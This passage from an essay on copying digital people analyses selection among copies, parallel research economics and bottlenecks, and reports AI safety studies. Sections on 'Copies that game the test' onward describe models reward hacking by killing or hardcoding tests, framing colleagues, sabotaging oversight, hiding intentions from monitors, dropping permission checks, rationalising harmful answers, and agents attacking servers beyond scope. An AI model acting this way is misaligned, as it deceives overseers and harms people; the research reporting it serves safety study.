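Suppose a quarter of the variance in the copies' results comes from lasting differences in skill, and the rest from the approach each copy was given and luck in how it turned out. The best of 100 copies beats the average copy by 2.51 standard deviations of the copies' results. On the next job, copies of the winner would on average beat the average copy by only a quarter of that, or 0.63. This is regression to the mean: people chosen for an unusually good result tend to do less well the next time.

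After a 30-day contest, skill might account for even less than a quarter of the difference, since all 100 engineers started with the same abilities. If each had spent a year studying fluid dynamics with a different teacher, more of the difference would probably last. Shulman's method of saving a worker at her best moment has the same weakness. She may have had an unusually productive hour because she was well rested and alert, which a saved state would preserve, or just because her work was easy, in which case the saved state wouldn't help her later copies.

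The employer could tell the difference with a trial like the one Karnofsky proposes for meditation. He could start 50 copies from the winner's saved state and 50 from the state all the contestants began with, give both groups the same new jobs, and compare their average results. An advantage of 0.63 standard deviations would be more than three times the standard error of the comparison, so he would usually detect it. The trial would be worth running before he made thousands of copies, but hardly for a single job.

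### Several rounds of selection

Copies of the winner start out identical, so selecting among them again gains nothing until they diverge. If they do, several rounds can gain much more than one large round. Suppose Shulman's training over generations runs for five rounds of 100 copies each, with the same values of ρ and r as before. If every round produces as much new variation as the first and the whole gain carries over, the total gain is about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.91 for a single round of 500 copies.

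The total gain depends mostly on the assumption about new variation. If its standard deviation halves in every round, because the best teaching methods have been found or the engineer is approaching her limits, five rounds gain about 1.5 standard deviations, and further rounds add almost nothing. Shulman's new training methods and software changes might keep producing differences for a long time, but most of the software changes would do harm, so many copies in each round would be useless as candidates.

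Some evidence from AI suggests that deliberately adding variety helps. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a method that makes a model's answers to the same problem differ more from each other. In one setting, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 5.27 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by 3.09 points on a harder set. The new method solved 54 percent of the 61 grade-school problems that the ordinary method had never solved, and 17 percent of the corresponding problems in the harder set. Some of this may be luck, because a second batch of ordinary attempts would probably have solved a few of these problems too. The smaller gain on the harder set suggests that adding variety helps most when a good answer is already within reach.

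### Combining what different copies learned

Keeping only the best copy's work discards whatever the other copies did better. The employer would gain much more if he could select parts separately. Suppose the cooling system has four parts whose weights vary independently and by equal amounts. Taking the lightest version of each part from 100 independent designs would save twice as much weight as taking the lightest whole design. The finished system would weigh about 40 kilograms instead of 50, provided the parts fit together. In general, tsvibt shows that selecting k equal parts separately multiplies the gain by √k. His example is choosing chromosomes individually instead of in whole sets of 23, which would multiply the gain by about 4.8.

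Engineers can often combine parts of drawings in this way. Minds like those of the pump and wiring specialists would be much harder to merge, because what each has learned is presumably spread through her brain and intertwined with her other memories.

The copies could write down what they learned, and the winner could read their reports before her employer saved her state again. This would work better for facts than for skills that take practice. At a day per report, reading the other 99 would take her more than three times as long as the 30 days she had spent on her own design, but every copy made from her afterwards would start with the reading done.

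## Whether many parallel attempts speed up progress

Even if the best of 100 copies does no better than one copy working alone, the employer may get an answer much sooner. Economists began to work out what that speed is worth in the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was studying how the US Air Force developed new weapons. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects the Air Force should run at once. He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

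### What a second prototype is worth

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype of a new fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. A design has a 40 percent chance of being good.

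The Air Force can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months with one prototype, or spend $88 million and wait about 51 months with two. The second prototype lowers the expected cost because the Air Force is less likely to be stuck with a poor design. A third saves another four months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Nelson calculated that three would be best if each month of delay cost $1 million.

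Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first turned out badly. With up to three prototypes in a row, the expected cost falls to about $80 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected wait rises to almost 66 months. Parallel work therefore mostly saves time, and how much to spend on saving time depends on how valuable the finished product is.

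Scherer also looked at long shots. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the most profitable number of simultaneous attempts is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If the attempts can run over two years, the best plan is to budget for 174 and cancel the second batch if the first succeeds. This is substantially more profitable and raises the chance of success to 83 percent, but the expected development time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years. Allowing a third and fourth year adds little. If a success brings in only $7,500 a year, no number of attempts is profitable.

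All this assumes that early trials are informative. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, reports that of 24 American weapon projects begun after the Second World War, only three ended up with the engine their planners first chose. Nine went through three or more engines. When first guesses are this bad, it makes sense to keep several options open until cheap tests narrow them down. But Klein argues that if the only way to learn whether a $100 million project will work is to spend all of it, the buyer may as well fund the best guess from the start.

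Copying digital people would make early trials much cheaper when the work requires only thinking. Designing a hundred cooling systems would require only computing time, but building working prototypes would also require metal and a workshop.

### How long the search takes

Suppose one of the engineer's problems takes at least 10 days of preparation, plus a search that lasts 100 days on average. Suppose also that she is as likely to find the answer on any one day of the search as on any other, however long she has been looking. She then needs 110 days on average. If n copies search independently and stop when the first one succeeds, the average time is:

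T(n) = 10 + 100/n days

| Copies | Average days to a solution | Copy-days of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 10,100 |

A hundred copies finish the work ten times as fast as one and use ten times as much computing. Adding another 900 saves less than one more day. The speed-up can never exceed 11 times, however many copies the employer adds, because extra copies don't shorten the 10 days of preparation.

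Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, derived this formula for computer programs that search partly at random. They ran one such program about 650 times on each of three mathematical puzzles to measure how its running time varied, then raced up to 256 copies of it against one another. On one puzzle, where the program had almost no minimum running time, 256 copies were about 290 times as fast as one (the excess over 256 is presumably due to chance). In earlier experiments on the same puzzle, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, up to 8,192. On the other two puzzles, 256 copies were only 45 and 48 times as fast as one, and the model predicts that no number of copies would be 100 times as fast.

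A saved state would reduce the computing needed. If the 10 days are spent on reading that every approach requires, one copy can do it before the employer makes the other 99. The answer still takes 11 days, but the computing falls from 1,100 copy-days to 110, the same as for one copy working alone. This wouldn't help if each approach needed its own groundwork.

Running one copy faster could be better still. At 100 times normal speed she would finish in 1.1 days, using the same 110 copy-days of computing, and she would never repeat a colleague's work. Extra copies are therefore most useful when the hardware can't run a single mind any faster, or when the work involves slow physical experiments that can run side by side.

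The formula also assumes that the copies search independently. If 100 copies of one engineer try only as many different approaches as 20 unrelated engineers would, the search takes 5 days instead of 1, and the whole job takes 15 days. Scherer found that sequential attempts become more attractive when researchers can learn from earlier failures, and that parallel attempts become more attractive when researchers can use one another's discoveries as they work.

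### Repeated work

Scherer simulated random throws at a dartboard with 100 squares to see how much effort independent researchers waste. Each square held a prize, and a few prizes were worth far more than the rest. About 36 of 100 throws landed on a square that had already been hit, and he counted those as worthless. He expected more repetition if one organization made all the throws and favoured certain broad approaches. An employer with 100 copies of the same engineer would be in roughly that position.

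The employer can avoid much of this by giving each copy a different square, as in the cooling system contest. But the employer can only assign approaches that somebody has already thought of.

Rival employers have less reason to try different approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two firms working on the same problem. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it takes the whole reward. Some duplication is sensible, since either firm may fail. But when one firm tries something unusual, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where that firm fails. Society gains from this, but the firm gets nothing when its rival wins. Both firms therefore stay too close to the obvious approach. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that the firms spend too much and, in many cases, take too many risks.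 *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* similarly concludes that some duplication is justified but competition can produce too much of it.

One employer with 100 copies could therefore make more progress than five rivals with 20 copies each, especially if all five had copied the same engineer. This is a drawback of the competitive markets that Hanson assumes.

Software contests provide some evidence from real people. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests with differing numbers of entrants. Entrants made less effort when they had more rivals, but an outstanding solution became more likely. The loss of effort mattered more when the problem was fairly predictable, and the chance of an outstanding solution mattered more when it was highly uncertain. That fits Nelson's advice to use parallel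 approaches when nobody knows what will work. Copies who cared more about the result than about who achieved it might not make less effort when they had many rivals, but their approaches would vary less than those of strangers.

### From one project to the whole economy

Charles Jones's growth models account for duplicated work with a single exponent, the λ in the research formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Tadepalli calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 1, no work overlaps, and 100 times as many researchers do 100 times as much effective research. If λ is 0.5, they do only ten times as much.

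Nobody knows λ precisely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* guesses that the amount of labour in frontier AI research has varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but by a factor of only about 100 after adjusting for the inefficiency of working in parallel. Those guesses imply a λ between 0.5 and 0.67.

New ideas also become harder to find, at a rate set by the exponent φ, so a one-time increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily. Suppose technology is improving by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and then stays there. If λ is 0.5, growth jumps to 20 percent. If λ/φ is 0.32, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, growth falls back to 2 percent after about 29 years, by which time technology is 4.4 times as productive as at the start. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),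 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

In Karnofsky's growth loop, extra output pays for more copies, which produce more output in turn. The condition given earlier for accelerating growth, that β + λ/φ must exceed 1, already allows for repeated work and harder ideas. With copying, the sum came to about 1.32, but the 0.32 is based on researchers who were all different people. If copies of a few minds repeated one another so much that λ fell by half, the sum would drop to about 1.16, and growth would still accelerate, though more slowly. Duplication alone therefore doesn't defeat Karnofsky's argument, so long as the economy can also expand everything else the copies need.

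### What the copies would have to wait for

Karnofsky's critics have a stronger case about those other needs. The engineer's 100 copies finish their designs in three days. If the employer's only test rig can test one design a day, finding the lightest will take more than three months, and making 1,000 copies would only lengthen the queue.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI training. Two processes use computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the computing power, even unlimited improvement in that one can at most double overall efficiency. Progress comes in a spurt that ends when the other process uses nearly all of the computing power.

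Something similar has happened in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week one year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised.

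For developers who used all of these tools, the estimated effects shrank at each step towards a finished product. They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180 percent and the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, but releases (packaged versions for users) rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fact that people still have to review the code and prepare it for release.

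They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weight on code and human effort, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 percent.

Users may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose in three and hardly changed in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people take time to find and adopt good ones, and we can't tell which from the data.

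The study was not randomized, so developers who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't in ways that matching doesn't account for. It also leaves out software that firms write for their own use. Still, the large drop from 180 to 30 percent is good evidence for Jones's view that the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

This would affect digital people less than it affects today's coding tools, because digital people could also do the reviewing. But copies reviewing work from their own lineage would tend to miss the same mistakes the designer did, and copying would not give customers more time to try new products.

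### Does computing power limit AI research?

AI research is the closest existing case of developers setting many copies of a capable system to work on one problem. Trial and error seems to suit this research. The research organization METR studied a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, each 1 percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, and two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Extra copies could try more ideas at once.

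METR also gave six AI models a highly optimized version of the task to improve, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help harvest apples but pick only the low-hanging fruit. More robots with the same reach would clear the lower branches sooner but leave the higher ones untouched. Similarly, 100 copies of one researcher might solve the easier problems sooner without solving the harder ones.

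Copies who do AI research would need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 percent of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If ideas can replace experiments, a large population of copies could make rapid progress on a fixed number of processors. Otherwise, most of them would soon be waiting for processors to run their experiments.

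The best direct attempt to find out was inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, computing power and research labour can replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI systems, they can't. The first result supports Karnofsky and the second supports his critics, but the data don't show which model is right.

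Other arguments rely on analogy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which argues that if ideas and experiments are complements, better software can speed up progress only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI admits that there is no good estimate of when that would happen, but points out that such complements are common elsewhere in the economy. The LessWrong reply describes an imaginary world where AI companies have their present staff but only a man with an abacus to do the computing. By the same reasoning, people there could conclude that modern processors would make AI progress only about four times faster, which is absurd. The example is a fair warning against extending a formula far beyond the data behind it, but it doesn't show how soon a bottleneck would appear at today's scale.

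Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware or more human researchers. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Research effort and the efficiency of AI training have both roughly tripled each year in recent years, so they assume that 1 percent more effort yields 1 percent more efficiency. They then use the relationship between computing power and index scores to calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

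The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very probably too optimistic.

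This counts against the idea that AI research is already accelerating by itself, but it is less of a problem for Karnofsky's argument, because the copies he describes could use their earnings to buy more computers. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest index points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

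## What would be selected along with success

An employer who duplicates the winning copy duplicates everything about her, whether or not it helped her win. She may have taken a foolish risk that happened to pay off, or found a flaw in the test. She may also have become careless or bitter during the trial for reasons unrelated to the result.

### Reckless winners

Suppose the employer tells 50 of the engineer's copies to work cautiously and 50 to gamble on untried ideas. On a scale where higher is better, the cautious copies' results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reckless copies' results have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Gambling makes the typical design worse, but the best reckless result averages about 4.0, compared with about 2.2 for the best cautious one. A reckless copy produces the best design about 97 percent of the time. If the employer ran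 just one copy of each kind, the cautious one would win 59 percent of the time.

If he only wants the winning design, he may even be right to encourage gambling. But if he makes 40 copies of the winner for other jobs and they keep gambling, regression to the mean will leave them doing worse, on average, than copies of the cautious engineers she beat.

He could have taken her score as a warning, because in this example a copy who scores 4 is almost certainly reckless, while a copy who scores 1 is more likely to be cautious than reckless. The lower scorer is therefore the better one to copy. Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the highest performers may also not be the most able when early success makes later success more likely. Denrell explains that extreme success then indicates a strong rich-get-richer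 process, not exceptional skill. An employer could create such a process by giving extra computing time to whichever copies were ahead after the first week.

More rounds of selection would not necessarily help. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a simple model in which performance is skill plus luck. The survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall, even though skill in the model is unrelated to risk-taking.

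The employer could test every copy on several jobs and rank them by their averages. In the example, he would need more than 20 jobs per copy before the best cautious average overtook the best reckless one, which would take over 60,000 engineer-days of computing instead of 3,000. Comparing the two groups takes much less computing. After four jobs each, the cautious group's lead of 0.5 would be about three times its standard error. But he can only make this comparison if he knows which copies are in each group. He knows this if he handed out the instructions himself, but not if some copies became reckless during a year of separate training.

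### Copies that game the test

A cooling system could win on weight because its designer left out a dust filter that the employer forgot to specify. Suppose one copy in 100 finds a shortcut like this, and the shortcut always earns the top score. A copy that took it will then win most contests among 100 copies and nearly all contests among 1,000, just as that many attempts would usually turn up a proof that one attempt in 100 finds. An employer who runs more copies therefore needs a better test.

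AI developers already have this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software adjusts it to behave more like the attempts that scored well. Whatever earned the score becomes more common, although no single copy wins outright. When a model earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, researchers call it reward hacking.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, and gave it hints about how to cheat. In some runs it learned to stop the program before the tests ran, or to write the expected answers into the code, and it ended up cheating almost every time. Other misconduct, across ten measures, rose as cheating took hold, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant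 and could gain influence by inventing evidence against a human colleague.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce a 2025 finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Their results, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, were less consistent. All four of their models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. In one run, a small model trained in a different way framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials. The largest model's other behavior hardly got worse when it learned to cheat.

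Other experiments had equally mixed results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat sabotaged oversight more often, but a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat gave no misaligned answers on the main test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) raised one model's cheating rate from 3 to 38 percent on a set of coding tasks it had not trained on. The model then took harmful actions slightly more often in another test, but its rates of the most extreme kinds of misconduct stayed close to zero.

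Cheating therefore seems to carry over to similar work much more reliably than to other conduct. An employer who made 40 copies of an engineer who cheats should expect all of them to cheat on exams, and might also find that they frame their colleagues. Cheating could carry over more or less widely in a human mind than in a language model.

Whether the model thought cheating was allowed also mattered. When Jose and Stastny told it during training that cheating on the task was acceptable, it still cheated, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from the same method, so the benefit may depend on the model. If the method works for people, an employer could tell the copies that looking for loopholes is part of the exercise. A copy who found one would then be following instructions and have less reason to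 think of herself as a cheat.

### Habits that spread over generations

Some traits could spread just because they help a copy to be chosen. Suppose 1 percent of digital workers tend to overstate their results, and this makes employers 20 percent more likely to pick them as templates in each round. Workers who overstate would be a majority after 26 rounds, or about 11 weeks if each round is a three-day contest. Hanson expects lenders to select borrowers' values on purpose, but overstatement could spread without anyone intending it.

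Other traits could spread by accident. Suppose that in each round, 5 percent of copies develop a harmful habit that doesn't affect their scores. If the employer keeps one copy per round, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten successive winners will develop the habit. Every later copy then inherits it unless something removes it.

The closest existing systems are AI agents that rewrite their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent that modifies itself. A benchmark scores each new version, and an archive keeps them all as possible parents of further versions. Rewriting the agent is itself a coding task, so a version that codes better should also be better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that progress in such a system depends on those two abilities improving together. They might not in other trades, since the engineer who designs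 the best cooling systems could easily be a poor teacher of the next generation.

Even in programming, the best performer need not have the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. Its method judges an agent by the combined scores of its descendants. According to a survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the method also makes some allowance for uncertainty. It chooses which family line to extend by drawing success rates at random from the range each line might plausibly have, so a line with few results so far still gets some chances.

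Suppose one copy of the engineer scores 90 on an exam and her descendants gain 1 point per generation, while another scores 80 and her descendants gain 4. The second line is ahead after four generations, but an employer who kept only the top scorer would have discarded it at the start. To find out which line ends up ahead, he has to train several generations of the one that looks inferior.

A descendant can also lose something its ancestor had. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had AI models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions before acting, to make them cheaper to run without letting through anything forbidden. The original program checked permission before every action. Later versions, which passed every test, saved money by storing the result and checking again only when a user's access token changed.

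Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a permission without changing the token. In 22 of 48 trials, the system kept choosing a program that acted without permission, although its archive contained a correct one every time, because it was ranking programs by scores from before the change. In the same way, an engineer could stay at the top of a firm's list because of an exam she took before the safety regulations changed.

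It is less clear how often selection alone makes minds worse. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for harm that comes from an agent's own updating under realistic pressure from users, without an attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work in which agents that trained themselves became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. But the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet established how common such drift is without an attacker. To find out, researchers would need harmless candidates to choose from, safety tests that stay fixed, and records of both the rejected and the kept candidates.

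### One fault in every copy

Even a carefully chosen template will have some weakness, and every copy will share it. Suppose one engineer in 100 has a blind spot about corrosion. If a firm hires 40 engineers separately, the chance that at least one has the blind spot is about one in three, and there is practically no chance that they all do. If it uses 40 copies of one engineer, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them have it and a 99 percent chance that none does. The average number of engineers with the blind spot is the same, but a firm can usually survive one bad cooling system, and perhaps not 40 that corrode in the same year.

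Farmers face this problem when they plant one variety over large areas. In 1970 a leaf blight spread through maize fields in the United States because most of the hybrid seed shared the same susceptibility.

Digital people would also face opponents who deliberately look for their weaknesses. Someone who stole a saved state could try thousands of lies, threats and bribes on it, restarting it after each failure, until one worked. The same approach would then probably work on every copy who had not changed much since the state was saved. An ordinary fraudster cannot practise on a victim this way, and an approach that works on one person may not work on another.

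Copies might also go wrong together. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, which Khursheed and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope.

### What the remedies cost

Good tests take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers made 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks during one AI training run. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the files' editing history. The developers had checked the tasks beforehand, but they found many of the faults only when increasingly capable systems were trying to maximize their scores. An employer who tests a hundred clever engineers should expect similar faults, because the engineers will search harder for loopholes than the person who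 wrote the test.

Hiding the answers reduces cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that held the solution in a file, and they cheated less as the file became harder to find. Two of them opened it every time when it was easy to reach and never when it was hidden. Hiding the file protects the test but doesn't show which models would have cheated if they could, so a copy who would read the answers may pass as honest because she didn't know where to look.

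The employer could instead leave an obvious loophole in one trial and reject every copy who used it. Over many rounds, though, he might end up with copies who are good at recognizing traps. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor taught models to hide their intentions.

A hidden exam would also let some cheats through. If five of 100 copies have gamed the main exam, and a hidden exam has a 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets past it is 41 percent. A copy who gets past it may well win, because her score on the main exam is inflated. Adding a second hidden exam with independent errors would cut the chance of any getting past both to about 5 percent. But an exam stops being hidden once copies who have taken it can describe it to others, so the employer has to keep writing new ones.

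Retesting worked well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the old scores with current ones and continued the search, all 48 trials ended with a program that was correct on the existing tests, though three of these programs still acted without permission in tests that combined events in new ways. Elsewhere in the study, the programs that remained after careful testing were still over 43 percent cheaper to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings on a program that runs only briefly. Frequent retesting is worthwhile for an engineer whose copies will fill 1,000 jobs for years, but may not be for one who will fill a single job.

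The employer also needs a rule for what happens when every candidate fails. In 14 cases from Zhang and colleagues, the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe. Keeping the current program by default left an unsafe program running every time, while going back to the original restored safety every time. An employer could do the same with digital people by restoring a saved state, but would lose whatever the lineage had learned since, which could be five years of training, and the old state might not fit current conditions. After another change of rules, every program in the archive failed, and the only safe choice was to stop until there was a working repair.

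An earlier state can also be a better starting point for further training. When AI models repaired 42 failed programs, six rounds of repairs to the current version left 14 unsafe, while six rounds that began from the original left one. Most of the difference came from one of the weaker models, and stronger ones repaired most programs either way. If a lineage has learned a bad habit, it may still be quicker to retrain a copy who never had it than to persuade the current copies to drop it.

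Keeping several lineages limits the damage from any one fault, but it means using people who are not quite the best. Assume again that copies share three-quarters of the variance in results and that the employer can judge quality perfectly. If he picks the best of 100 engineers and then the best of her 100 copies, the winner is about 3.4 standard deviations better than the average engineer. If he instead takes the best four engineers and runs 25 copies of each, the four winners average about 2.8 standard deviations better. He gives up nearly a fifth of the gain and has to pay for four courses of training whenever the work changes.

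In return, the lineages may fail in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules, programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol mostly acted without permission, those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse work that was allowed, and those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. In other trials, Qwen's programs caused most of the trouble. The benefit would be smaller if the same flawed exam had selected all four lineages, since each could have learned to exploit the same flaw.

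### Selecting for trustworthiness

Selection could also help the employer, because the staged situations that Shulman proposes for checking loyalty could show which copies are honest. Testers could start 500 copies from one saved state and put each in a different situation, such as one where money is left unguarded or a superior asks for a false report. No copy would remember the others' tests, whereas a human job candidate learns from every interview.

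Selecting for character as well as skill might sacrifice little skill. Suppose honesty is unrelated to engineering skill. The employer rejects the half of his 100 copies who do worst on tests of honesty, then keeps the best engineer among the other 50. If the attempts are independent, his expected gain in engineering skill falls only from 2.51 to 2.25 standard deviations. If the honesty tests correlate 0.6 with real honesty, the remaining copies are on average about half a standard deviation more honest than the whole group. Rejecting 90 of the 100 would reduce the expected gain in skill much more, to 1.54 standard deviations.

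He could gain more by applying the same tests when choosing whom to copy, since strangers differ more in character than copies do. Shulman advises selecting the first digital people carefully, which takes advantage of this greater variation.

AI experiments suggest that good character can partly survive later pressure. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to follow written rules, including one against gaming tests, and then rewarded it for breaking them. It still learned to cheat on programming tasks, and continuing to reward it for following the rules in conversation did not help. But on written tasks unlike those in the training, it cheated only about half as often as a model without the rules.

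The rules also made the models more likely to excuse their harmful answers. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, those with the rules eventually complied about as often as the one without. But 92 percent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent of the other model's. One called a shiv, an improvised knife, "just a small weapon". After training that rewarded cheating, the models with the rules cheated on programming tasks where monitors found it harder to catch them. An employer who picked copies for their principles and then put them through contests that rewarded cheating might get copies who were good at making excuses.

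Jose and Stastny found a further limit to testing. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then expressed that view consistently, even in debate and under hostile questioning. They hoped a model with this view could learn to cheat without behaving worse in other ways. Instead, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its stated views on reward hacking did not predict this, though the documents alone had already made it more likely to misbehave in one test involving a planned monitoring system.

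A digital person who expressed the right views could therefore still change for the worse in later contests, and employers would have to test her descendants again after each round. Removing the reward for cheating may do more good than instilling the right opinions. When Jose and Stastny repaired the faulty tests, the same training no longer made the model's other conduct worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the best ways of discouraging a small model from exploiting loopholes left it performing about as well as models trained without loopholes. If that holds for digital people, an employer could have copies that were both capable and honest, but he would have to keep finding the faults in his tests before the copies did.

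## Who would receive the gains

Suppose an employer finds an engineer who is both outstanding and honest, and copies of her take a million jobs. Someone will profit from her advantage over the next-best candidate, but it may not be the copies who do the work. In such a world, digital workers could earn much more similar wages than people do now, while a few lineages did most of the work and the owners of computers, shares and saved states grew far richer than everyone else.

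### Equal wages, unequal wealth

Skilled people earn more today partly because they are scarce. If employers could copy a lawyer as cheaply as a janitor, that scarcity would disappear. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on the economics site Econlib, Hanson expects easy copying to reduce wage inequality greatly, "although not necessarily wealth inequality". Employers would also hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

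Wealth could stay unequal because workers on the same wage may live for very different lengths of time. Hanson makes this point in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014). Suppose two copies each save $1,000 a year and earn 2 percent on it. If one stops after 40 years and the other runs for 200, the first ends with about $60,000 and the second with about $2.6 million.

### What the best lineage could charge

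In *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post drafted for the book's paperback edition, Hanson calculates that among 10 billion people whose abilities follow a bell curve, the best is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean but only 0.147 above the runner-up. Assuming that productivity follows a log-normal distribution, as wages roughly do, he finds that the best person at a task produces four to five times as much as the median person, over 3 percent more than the second best and 5 percent more than the third.

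When lineages compete on price, the best one profits only from its lead over the second best. Suppose a copy of the second-best engineer costs $100,000 a year to run and designs 100 cooling systems a year. If her lineage competes as hard as it can, it charges $1,000 per system, which just covers her running costs. A copy of the best engineer costs the same to run but designs 103 systems, so at that price she makes a profit of $3,000. If she charged more, customers would go to the second best. A median engineer with the same running costs would have to charge over $4,000 per system to cover them, so customers get most of the benefit of replacing her.

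Hanson expresses the premium as free time. On a 70-hour week, the best worker could take an extra 20 minutes off each day without losing her job to the runner-up. If the top two lineages agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes and the second-best 10.

He thinks 20 minutes of leisure a day is too low an estimate, partly because most human traits have more extreme outliers than a bell curve would produce. Over the 11 years before he wrote, each of the five richest people was about 10 percent richer than the next, and a gap that large would allow about an hour.

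His figures also assume a narrow spread of productivity. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) reports that US truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times the median for their occupation, while actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for theirs. If engineers' productivity varied as much as truck drivers' pay, the best of 10 billion would be about 4 percent ahead of the runner-up, close to Hanson's result. The lead would be about 18 percent if productivity varied as much as actors' pay, though actors' pay is a poor measure of how good they are.

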